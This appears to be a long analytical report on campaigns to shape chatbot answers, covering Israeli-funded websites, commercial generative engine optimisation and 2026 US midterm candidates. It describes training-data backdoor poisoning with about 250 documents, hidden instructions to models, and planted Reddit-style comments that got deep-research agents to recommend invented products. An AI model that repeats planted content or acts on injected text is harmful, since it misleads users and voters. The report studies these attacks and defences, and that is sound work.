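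The Washington Examiner counted at least 11 websites in the network, each with its own name and subject. Paxpoint covers Israel's efforts for peace, Allyvia covers its alliance with the United States, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checking site. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the network published hundreds of pages of articles about the war. Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the opening of Drop Site's report, which the Quincy Institute republished as *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026).

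Clock Tower X is much more open than the Pravda network. The U.S. Department of Justice lists more than 35 filings of the company's published material between late May and early August 2026, and every site carries a notice that the company distributes the material on Israel's behalf. The Intercept pointed out that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom to see this notice. Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned who was behind the site, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

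### Whether Israel's websites have changed answers

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from its sites, but would not publish any data. An Axios reporter ran a ChatGPT search about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). The Washington Examiner also failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites.

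Drop Site News had more success when it asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source, according to Drop Site's account, relayed in Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026). Copilot cited Parscale's sites too.

These results do not really conflict, because the three chatbots that cited nothing from the network are different products from the two that did. Copilot also produced almost all the Pravda citations in the Harvard study. Some chatbots may be less selective about the pages they retrieve. Claims that the campaign does or does not work on chatbots in general are therefore too broad.

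A citation also doesn't show that the website caused the answer. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" before Allyvia existed, since many American politicians and newspapers hold the same view. Testing this would require answers to the same questions from before and after the sites appeared, or a version of the chatbot that could not retrieve them. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis of chatbot answers and training data told it that the campaign was working, but they were judging its effect on answers, and nobody has published a measurement of its effect on users' opinions. Overall, American opinion moved against Israel during the campaign. Axios cited a Pew survey in which 60% of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53% a year earlier. The websites may still have had an effect, since opinion might have fallen further without them, but any effect was too small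 to offset that of the war and the news coverage of it.

A second Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, has produced a similar dispute. It presents itself as a research institute, but an American advertising firm called Piro runs it. It published more than 100 unsigned articles in less than a month, each with a question as its headline, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. 404 Media tested three of the articles with an AI detector, which classified all three as machine-written. Two invoices to Piro totalled $1 million.

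Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, wrote that Politico had found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing Hanover articles in answers about Gaza and antisemitism. But Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* attributed those tests to Piro, which sells this service and has an interest in a positive result. When Novara put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none used Hanover as a source.

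### What a small number of documents can do in training

All these tests looked mainly at citations, but a chatbot that cites neither Pravda nor Paxpoint could still have learned from them in training. Drop Site was concerned about training and cited the finding that about 250 malicious documents can be enough to corrupt a model.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which researchers trained models of several sizes and planted a "backdoor", or hidden reaction to a particular trigger, in them. The models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a certain rare phrase and otherwise behaved normally. About 250 training documents were enough to plant the backdoor in both the smallest model and the largest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text.

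This finding contradicts the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as the data grew. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the size of the web offers little protection against an operation like the Pravda network, which publishes 250 articles in under an hour.

But changing a model's political answers is a different task from planting a backdoor. The trigger phrase appeared in no other documents, so nothing in the training data contradicted what the model learned about it. A model learns about Ukraine or Israel from a huge number of documents that disagree with one another, and 250 more would have to compete with all of them. Producing gibberish in response to one phrase is also much simpler than keeping a consistent slant across the countless ways users ask about these subjects. The researchers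 said they did not know whether the result would hold for more complex behaviours or larger models.

The finding is more worrying for subjects that hardly anyone writes about, such as an invented scandal or an obscure official, because a few hundred documents might make up most of a model's training data on the subject. The experiment did not test this. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a network's pages and one without, and ask both the same political questions. The companies that train the largest models are in the best position to run it, since they know which pages they used.

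## Commercial optimisation of chatbot answers

Israel's contract with Clock Tower X is a well-documented example of a service that many businesses now buy. Firms that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) offer to get a client's name into AI answers, usually as a recommended product or supplier. Researchers have tested the methods mostly on shopping and general questions. Their results suggest that improving a page's wording usually has little effect on the answers, but that getting text into the model's input can change them considerably.

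### Who pays and what they buy

AI recommendations usually come as short lists. In *GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025), Sarah Gray of the marketing agency Amsive says the aim is "being the answer, instead of one of 10 blue links". A company ranked sixth in search results can still win customers who scroll down, but one that an AI answer omits gets nothing from it.

A chatbot can recognise a product but rarely suggest it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, cites a test on 112 startups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when the researchers named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to open questions about what to use.

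Public relations departments are among the buyers. Axios' *Nobody owns GEO* reports a 2026 survey of 1,115 communications professionals by Muck Rack, which sells them software. Of those surveyed, 73% called GEO at least somewhat important to their strategy, and 55% were seeking coverage in respected publications partly to influence AI answers.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of generative engine optimisation (GEO), uses the websites and blogs of specialist firms such as Profound, AirOps and Goodie to describe their services. The firms use language models to predict what customers will ask and to write material that answers those questions. They publish it on the client's site and on sites that chatbots often cite, such as Reddit, then measure their own results by tracking how often each chatbot mentions the client.

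### When paying for rank improves results

Spending of this kind doesn't always make results worse. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, built an economic model of SEO that does nothing to improve a page and only games the ranking. Two websites compete for one unpaid link, and the search engine gives it to the site with the higher score:

score = q + αe + ε

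Here q is the site's quality, e is its SEO effort, α is how strongly effort affects the ranking, and ε is the search engine's random error in judging quality. Effort costs a site e²/2, and each site chooses the most profitable amount given what visitors are worth to it.

Suppose one site is better by 1 point, the error for each site can be up to 1 point in either direction, and α is 1. If neither site does any SEO, the better one gets the link 87.5% of the time. If both do SEO and the link is worth 2 to the better site and 1 to the worse one, the better site spends more and gets the link 92% of the time. If the values are reversed, the worse site spends more and the better site's chance falls to about 78%. SEO therefore corrects some of the search engine's mistakes when the best sites have the most to gain, and adds to them when the worst sites do, as with a scam that earns a lot from each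 victim.

Sponsored results change which sites gain from SEO. A user who clicks the top unpaid link and finds a poor site can go back and try the sponsored link, which the better site can buy. The poor site then gains nothing from ranking first and has no reason to pay for SEO. The better site still has a reason, because visitors from the unpaid link cost it nothing. In the model, more effective SEO then helps the better site even if the worse one values visitors more, as long as both can afford the minimum bid and users don't mind looking further. The search company loses advertising revenue, which Berman and Katona suggest may be why search companies oppose SEO so strongly.

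This reassuring result depends on users recognising a poor site and continuing to search. Someone who accepts the one name in an AI answer may never look at another. A false claim about a candidate is even harder to detect, because readers can't try it out as they could a product.

### The first GEO experiment

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the practice its name and proposed a way to measure a source's visibility in an answer:

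visibility = Σ [w × e^(−p/n)] / W

The sum covers every sentence that cites the source. For each sentence, w is the number of words and p is the position in the answer. The answer has n sentences and W words in total, and e is about 2.718. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% for each answer. If an answer has three sentences of equal length, each citing a different source, the sources score about 45%, 32% and 23%. The formula gives earlier sentences more weight on the assumption that readers pay more attention to them, which the researchers did not test.

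They took questions from a set of 10,000, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each, and had it write an answer. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in nine ways and compared the answers. This table shows the average visibility of the rewritten page for six of the rewrites.

| Edit | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | – |
| Repeating words from the question | 17.7% | −8% |
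| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Adding citations | 24.6% | +27% |
| More fluent writing | 24.7% | +28% |
| Adding statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Adding quotations | 27.2% | +41% |

The last row is the main source of the claim that GEO can raise visibility "by up to 40%". Martinez points out that marketers often present this as a promise of a high ranking in ChatGPT. The figure means that a page the model had already received took up a larger share of the answer. The researchers also tried some of the edits on Perplexity, where quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them.

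The edits did not have to be true either. In one example, the language model added "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots to a page about automation, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Adding statistics raised visibility most for questions about law and government, debates and matters of opinion, where an invented figure could do harm.

### Why a later test found so little

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested much the same edits on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents in six subject areas. It also tested two new methods, one combining the earlier edits and one placing a summary for the AI system at the top of the page. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, and all three used the new methods in product recommendations. No method worked reliably for answering questions, or at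 all on a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers measured how many places a page moved up in the answer's citation order. They compared the edits with putting the page first among those the model received, as successful SEO might do.

| Subject | Places gained with the best edit | Places gained by putting the page first |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 |
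| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| General web questions | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| News | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Debates | 0.32 | 1.54 |

Adding statistics to pages on debate questions moved them down by an average of 0.80 places, although Aggarwal and colleagues had found that debate was among the subjects where statistics helped most.

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures, because a page can supply more of an answer's words and still be the third source it cites. Most of the earlier paper's position-adjusted scores rose, as the first table above shows, although Puerto and colleagues argue that they generally fell, which would support their own result. The two teams also used different models, all now several generations old, so neither set of figures is a good guide to how much an edit would achieve today.

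The studies agree more about competition. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the top page lost 30.3%. They hoped this would help small publishers, but it would equally help a page that Google had ranked low because it was unreliable. When Puerto and colleagues raised the number of competing pages using the same method from one to ten, the average gain shrank towards zero, since the pages can't all move up the same list. Sellers may still feel obliged to pay for optimisation, for fear of falling behind.

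Both teams gave the model its pages in advance, as most researchers in the field still do, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). On the open web, an edit can also affect whether the system finds the page. Suppose a system retrieves a page in 10% of searches and cites it in 20% of those cases, so 2% of answers cite it. An edit that raises the 20% to 28% is a 40% improvement. But if the same edit cuts retrieval from 10% to 7%, still only about 2% of answers cite the page.

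In SAGEO Arena, a test that Martinez describes, a system had to find pages among 171,003 documents. Rewriting a page's main text made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and 6% less likely to be cited in the answer.

All these results concern open edits to a page's text. Hidden instructions to the model, a form of attack, have sometimes worked better. Martinez cites an experiment in which such methods raised the rate at which AI systems recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%.

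### Self-ranking pages, a false contest and a Chinese exposé

First Page Sage, an American marketing firm, has about 70 web pages explaining why it is the best in one industry or another, from aviation to recruiting. When Kapelke asked ChatGPT for the best SEO agency for cybersecurity companies, it answered that the firm was "frequently ranked No. 1" in lists of such agencies. The source was First Page Sage's own website. The firm's chief executive, Evan Bailyn, said that AI platforms "really trust" a ranking if the criteria are good and it "seems a little scientific".

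Bailyn was describing his own product, and he also gave a more conventional explanation. He said that a company should be among Google's top five results and appear in two or three lists. This advice is largely SEO, and it fits Puerto and colleagues' finding that a page's position matters more than its wording. With GEO, the chatbot can also turn a firm's praise of itself into what sounds like a general opinion.

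In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little work it can take to change chatbots' answers. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he had heard that a single blog post could do it. He therefore published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own little-visited website, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Germain reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT and Google's AI then gave answers describing him as a champion. According to the article's headline, the work took 20 minutes.

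The subject made this much easier. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data showed practically no searches for it. The subject was a data void, whereas a page about the best laptop would compete with thousands of others. The test still shows that an AI system may repeat an unsupported claim from one unknown website.

China's state broadcaster reported on a larger-scale version in March 2026, in its annual programme on consumer rights. According to CGTN, the broadcaster's international channel, GEO companies used software to write many misleading articles and posted them through many accounts. AI systems then found the same claim in several places and treated the repetition as confirmation. Some companies also offered to spread false information about a client's competitors.

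One company said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put a product among the top three recommendations on virtually any AI platform. CGTN gave no independent measurement of either claim. The second can't be true for every client if more than three of them sell the same thing.

### What an independent test would need

A screenshot of a chatbot recommending a client proves very little, because answers vary so much. Martinez cites a study that followed four AI search systems for 45 days. Repeated answers to the same question shared only about 34% to 42% of the sources that appeared in either answer. The researchers suggested asking each question at least seven or eight times. ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of attempts, so a vendor that counts only answers with citations can make a client look far more visible than it is.

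A test also needs a comparison group. In one case Martinez describes, visits from ChatGPT to a website grew 5.7-fold after the owners optimised some of its pages. But visits to the pages they left unchanged also grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82, with a plausible range of 1.31 to 2.54. Even this estimate is uncertain, because they often found effects of similar size when they repeated the analysis with false start dates.

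An independent researcher could test the Chinese company's promise by taking 40 comparable products, choosing 20 at random for the service, and asking several chatbots about all 40 before and after. The researcher, not the vendor, would have to choose the questions, since almost anyone can succeed on a question as obscure as Germain's. The test should also run for months, record sales as well as mentions, and include rival clients of the same vendor. Martinez found no study showing that any technique reliably makes pages easier for AI systems to find across platforms and over time.

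### Planted comments in research reports

An outsider who can't get a new page to rank may be able to add text to one that already does. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three openly available AI systems that run many searches on one question and write a long report. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the same pages kept returning, so a single bad page could still matter despite the number of searches. User-generated content, which almost anyone can write, made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved, and most of it came from Reddit. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

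The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. When a system retrieved a chosen page, their software took the short extract that the search engine returned and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business.

| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Share of those reports naming the invention | Share of all reports naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
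| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the best estimate of the overall effect, but it may be too high for this version of the attack, because a real search engine's extract shows only part of a page and might leave out the planted comment. The researchers avoided this problem in another test by giving the systems whole Reddit threads, with a longer planted text at the end of each one. Although that text was at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, the invented name appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

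The manipulation worked less often on some topics. When the systems retrieved the altered page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the model treated an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible.

After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements said people were already trying to plant such comments. The researchers therefore tested 460 questions based on posts in similar groups. In 10% of cases, the report named a compound that does not exist.

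The questions were not typical, because the researchers chose topics on which people often rely on Reddit and manipulation could be profitable. The systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the researchers assumed that moderators would leave the comments up. Commercial products differ widely in their exposure. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 in OpenAI's equivalent. The researchers did not attack either product, because they would have had to publish false information on the real web.

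### Technical defences

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. They warn that this sacrifices useful advice, but the average score a language model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The scores may not reflect what was lost, since content such as first-hand accounts of cancelling a contract is hard to find elsewhere.

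Filters that look for strange text did not work. They can catch attacks made of garbled words, but the planted recommendations were more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so a filter would have removed the genuine comments first.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a two-stage system called GEO Defender. The first stage is a ranking program trained to put rewritten pages below their originals and other relevant pages. The second is a set of written guidelines for how the answering model should judge the remaining sources, developed from earlier successes and failures. The researchers tested the system on 616 cases, each with nine ordinary pages and one they had rewritten using one of seven GEO methods. The figures below are averages for five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

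| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages, compared with answers when no page was rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Fixed warning to the model | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The defence also worked against four rewriting methods that the researchers had not used to build it. But they counted an attack as successful whenever an answer used the rewritten page as a source, even if nothing in the answer was false. Li and colleagues describe the rewritten pages as factually consistent with the originals, and the models would presumably have used some of those originals anyway. The fall from 50.32% to 6.20% therefore shows that GEO Defender can detect and demote optimised writing, but does not show that it can detect false claims.

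That could be unfair to honest publishers. A charity that adds accurate statistics and quotations to its website might lose its place to one that doesn't. A false page written in plain prose, like Germain's, might still get through, because catching it would require checking whether the South Dakota contest took place.

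## Candidates' efforts to change chatbot answers in the 2026 US midterms

American candidates and political groups took up similar methods before the elections of 3 November 2026. Mostly they rewrote their websites, filled in profiles on reference sites and paid for software that showed them how chatbots were answering voters. Some vendors proposed more aggressive services. There is good evidence that a candidate in an obscure race can get new facts into an AI answer, but much weaker evidence that this makes a chatbot recommend that candidate. The vendors mostly measured chatbots' answers rather than any effect on votes.

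Many campaigns did nothing to change chatbot answers. About six months before the election, NOTUS, a political news site, interviewed more than a dozen strategists, and many admitted that they and their organisations had spent little time thinking about chatbots. Some pointed out that campaigns still neglected ordinary SEO.

### Dustin Lloyd's website

Dustin Lloyd, a 33-year-old Army veteran, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Missouri's state legislature. People in his community knew him well, but chatbots gave only basic information about him and left out his focus on helping small businesses, according to *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The Straits Times, 2026, republished from The New York Times). When asked whom voters should support in the primary, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, and cited her focus on small businesses.

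Lloyd then published a page of questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. In later tests, chatbots connected his personal history to his policy goals, and the one that had recommended Lakins now favoured Lloyd.

The new biographical detail is better evidence that the edit worked than the new recommendation is. Few people write about a primary for a state legislature, so Lloyd was filling something close to a data void. If a chatbot repeats a fact that appears only on a candidate's new page, it almost certainly got the fact from there. The recommendation is harder to trace to the edit, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently even when nobody has edited anything.

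The Center for Campaign Innovation, a research group, measured this variation in a September study of 161 House and Senate candidates. When its researchers asked a chatbot the same question about a candidate twice, the two answers were equally favourable only 66% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026).

Suppose a chatbot recommends Lakins 60% of the time and Lloyd 40% of the time, and Lloyd's edit to his website has no effect. Someone who asks once before the edit and once after it has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of seeing Lakins first and then Lloyd. If 400 candidates in this position edited their websites, the edit would appear to have worked for about 96 of them. These percentages are invented, but the group that advised Lloyd did plan to endorse close to 400 candidates in 2026, and a candidate whose answer got worse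 would not help it promote its software.

Asking more often would help. With the same odds, asking 20 times before the edit and 20 times after it should produce about 8 recommendations for Lloyd in each set, and a rise to 16 would hardly ever happen by chance. But even a clear rise could have another cause, such as a change to Lakins's own website, a local newspaper article about Lloyd, or an update to the chatbot. A researcher could check by asking about similar candidates who had changed nothing, or by taking Lloyd's page down to see whether the recommendation went back to Lakins.

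### CampSight

Lloyd's advice came from CampSight, a tool that Run for Something Action Fund launched in June. The fund is part of a network that recruits young progressives to run for state and local office. According to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), the project began with an attempt to check ChatGPT's answers about the group's 400 or so endorsed candidates in 2025. Run for Something (2026) announced that the tool had analysed more than 300,000 conversations about campaigns by the time it launched.

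A campaign enters its website address, and the software identifies the issues and types of voter that matter most to the campaign. Every day, it asks the main chatbots questions as if it were one of those voters. A single mother who cares about childcare may get a different answer from a retiree who cares about Social Security. The software uses ordinary browser sessions because, according to CampSight, chatbots answer differently when a program contacts them directly. It records how each candidate ranks, how favourable the answers are and which sources they cite, then combines the results into a daily "GEOScore". It also gives the campaign a list of recommended edits, ranked by expected effect.

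The tool assessed Lloyd's website as weak, along with his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, a non-partisan encyclopedia of American politics. It suggested keywords for his policy pages and code to improve his SEO, according to a NOTUS story published by Times of San Diego. It also recommended posting threads on Reddit.

Simulating voters is sensible, but it may not reproduce what real voters see. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers were collecting data on this but were still developing rigorous ways to analyse it, and thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. A daily score will change even if nobody edits a page, and a campaign could easily mistake an ordinary rise or fall for the result of its own work.

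In CampSight's most convincing case, a candidate for the board of a Denver-area transit district found that chatbots sometimes answered that the office wasn't real. He got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). This also helped his opponents and anyone trying to find out what the board does.

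Vendors' advice about where else to publish is less dependable. Amanda Litman, co-founder of Run for Something, said that chatbots cited Facebook and Instagram far less than Reddit and LinkedIn. But *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), the progressive investor Higher Ground Labs' account of an event where Run for Something also spoke, listed Facebook among the most-cited sites. Different chatbots, races or questions could explain the disagreement.

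### Caucus AI and the 12-minute test

Caucus AI, founded by the two chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, records ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok's answers about candidates for the Senate, the House and governorships, along with the sources used in those answers.

The company also found in a test that newly published Wikipedia text took about 12 minutes to reach a chatbot's answer. Ordinary SEO can take months to work, but a Wikipedia edit adds text to a page that AI systems already retrieve.

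This result shows that a claim can get in quickly, but it doesn't show how long the claim stays. Wikipedia's volunteers may remove a bad edit, and political operatives told NOTUS that the site was already harder for campaigns to edit than other sources. Still, a false accusation that stays up for an hour could reach anyone who asks a chatbot about the candidate in that time. Whoever revised Sarah Palin's Wikipedia entry in 2008 had to wait for people to look it up, but a chatbot can now pass on such a revision to people who never open Wikipedia.

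Some campaign material appears in chatbot answers without any technical work. When Caucus AI asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, all three mentioned her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom." Meg Schwenzfeier, a co-founder of Caucus AI, said the company was still trying to find out why. One possible reason is that no other candidate uses the phrase, so every page that contains it is about Peltola.

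### Opposition research, Ossoff's website and Steyer's defeat

American Bridge, a liberal group that collects damaging information about Republican candidates, began a serious effort in 2025 to get its findings into AI answers. It published its research documents in an easily searchable form. Kelsie Taggart, a vice president of the group, said they were still working out how to do this. Chris Bowers had a similar aim in 2006 when he asked bloggers to link Republicans' names to hostile articles, but he used newspaper stories rather than his own research.

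Opposition research can be useful without dominating a chatbot's answer. When a NOTUS reporter asked ChatGPT about Roy Cooper's record on crime, it listed his critics' accusations and then his supporters' defence. Cooper was the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, and Republicans were trying to make crime the main issue in the race.

NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study by Evertune, an AI marketing company, for Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. Evertune compared chatbots' answers about the positions of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, and his Republican challenger, Mike Collins. The answers repeatedly cited Ossoff's issue pages, which Evertune attributed to the pages' detail and clear labels. Republicans did better on the economy, where chatbots gave a coherent account of the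 party's argument for more energy production and cheaper government but a scattered account of the Democrats' position.

Evertune's explanation is reasonable, but two candidates are too few to test it. Ossoff was a sitting senator, so his pages may have ranked higher for reasons unrelated to their layout. The study also found that chatbots would not endorse anyone, which doesn't fit the recommendations in Lloyd's race. The wording of the question probably explains the discrepancy. Claude at first declined to tell a Los Angeles voter how to fill in her ballot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). After she described her politics and asked for strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

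The Center for Campaign Innovation's study is better evidence of how citations affect answers, because it covered 3,816 answers in 80 races. Campaign websites appeared in 55% of the answers and supplied 15% of all citations, while the regional press supplied about 30%. Answers that cited a candidate's own website were no more favourable than the rest, but they could still describe an issue the way the campaign does. A campaign that pays for more citations may therefore get its wording into an answer without making the answer more favourable.

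In a case study, Run for Something presented unflattering chatbot answers about Tom Steyer as a contributing factor in his defeat in California's primary for governor. Steyer, a billionaire, spent more than $200 million of his own money on the race but came third, and only the top two candidates advanced to the general election. The group reported that chatbots ranked him sixth among the candidates on working-class affordability, the cost of living and education funding, and that they often cited threads from Reddit's California forum.

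The rankings alone don't show that chatbot answers cost Steyer votes. He did better with voters than in the chatbots' lists, and the lists may have reflected doubts that voters had already picked up from the news or Reddit. Showing an effect would require comparing voters who had asked a chatbot with similar voters who hadn't. One voter's experience suggests how such an effect could happen. Robert Siebelink, faced with 61 candidates, used Claude to narrow his choice to Steyer and Xavier Becerra, asked it about strategy, and picked Becerra.

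Steyer's ranking suggests that a candidate can outspend everyone else and still get poor AI answers, at least if the money goes to conventional campaigning.

### The Visigent proposal

In October, Reuters reported that Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, had prepared a presentation for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to Massachusetts governor Maura Healey. It laid out a plan to spend money on getting ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to present Minogue as the preferred choice on important issues. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters story under the title *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*.

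Visigent proposed to create hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots to use. It would buy placements on respected websites that chatbots already cited, and produce material for YouTube and Reddit. It would then track the chatbots' answers to political questions and keep altering the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

The firm's chief executive, Thomas Howell, said that consulting fees started at $5,000 a month and could reach $50,000 with paid media, placements or influencer outreach. The presentation also listed a possible $200,000 bonus for a "category win". The firm measures its work by "AI recommendation share", how often chatbots include the candidate in their answers. A bonus based on this measure would need strict rules, because a vendor that chose the questions and the test date could sometimes earn it by luck.

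Reuters did not report that Minogue's campaign had adopted the plan, and the campaign did not respond to its questions. Howell said Visigent had six political campaigns as clients but would not name them. The presentation is therefore good evidence of what was for sale in 2026, but not of what any candidate bought or whether the service worked.

Parts of the plan could also conflict with Google's rules on mass-produced pages and unmarked paid links, depending largely on whether the policy pages contained anything useful and how Visigent labelled the placements. Hundreds of near-identical pages about housing would be risky, but a long, well-organised set of pages on a governor's many responsibilities might be acceptable.

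### How many voters ask chatbots

Vendors have an incentive to describe chatbots as a major source of political information. Survey estimates of how many people use them this way range from 8% to 25%. Van Green (2026) reported the 8% figure for the Pew Research Center in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* gives the Rainey Center's figure of 9%, and Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) gives 15%. EconoTimes collected the other figures, which come from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation and AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

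| Survey | Date in 2026 | Sample | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 12–18 October | 5,273 adults | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Rainey Center | May | Voters | Ever having used AI to learn about politics or decide something as a voter | 9% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Having used AI, or planning to, to decide whom to vote for | 10% |
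| Change Research, with Caucus AI | 5–10 May | 1,892 registered voters | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| AAPC Foundation | 14–22 September | Likely voters | Planning to use AI to research a race on their ballot | About 20% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Having used AI, or planning to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |

Cameron Hickey, who runs the National Conference on Citizenship, told Reuters that 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote.

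Much of the spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. AP-NORC got 10% and 21% from the same people in the same week by asking about different purposes. Asking about plans also raises the figures, because some people who intend to research a race never do. Pew's survey was the latest and found the lowest share, so growth in AI use can't explain the differences.

Sampling may also matter. Pew recruits its panel at random, while Change Research found its respondents through online advertisements and text messages and surveyed them all online. People who answer an online advertisement may be more likely than average to use a chatbot. For these reasons, Pew's 8% is the best estimate of how many adults were asking chatbots about the election shortly before it. The share who ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics may be much higher. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*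 (2026), about 56% of adults said they never did this, so as many as 44% do it at least occasionally.

Of the 8% of US adults who Pew found use chatbots for election information, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard or read, and 40% had asked for suggestions about how to choose a candidate. The last group is about 3% of all adults. This figure is rough because only 427 respondents used chatbots for election information, and the margin of error for those respondents is 5.7 percentage points, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

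People may not ask often either. Evertune estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week. If the estimate covers the whole country, this would be about one question a week for every 30 people in 8% of American adults, a group of more than 20 million. The voters campaigns most want to reach also seem less interested. In the Change Research survey, only 9% of those undecided about the congressional election were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters.

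Google may reach far more people, because 62% of respondents in the same survey expected to use its search engine to learn about candidates. Caucus AI and Anchor Change both point out that many of them could see an AI summary without looking for one. However, Google doesn't always provide a summary for election searches. Summaries began disappearing midway through tests by States United, an organisation that works on election administration.

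### Errors that campaigns did not cause

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers on common questions about registration, voting, candidates and vote counting. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. It found no errors in January and February 2026.

That improvement is probably real but not quite as large as it looks. The first round covered six states, while the second covered only three. On about 2 February, Google also began replacing its written answers to many election questions with a plain list of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers in the second round were such lists, so they had no text that could be wrong.

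Omissions were a much bigger problem than errors. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. It did worst on Arizona, which had at least nine candidates. But people who monitored hundreds of answers about California's primary for governor told Higher Ground Labs that the leading chatbots did well at listing all the candidates. California's race was probably easier because it attracted so much coverage. Litman's team found that for a time chatbots didn't list the Democrat running for the US Senate in Mississippi, which the team blamed on a lack of well-organised information about the race.

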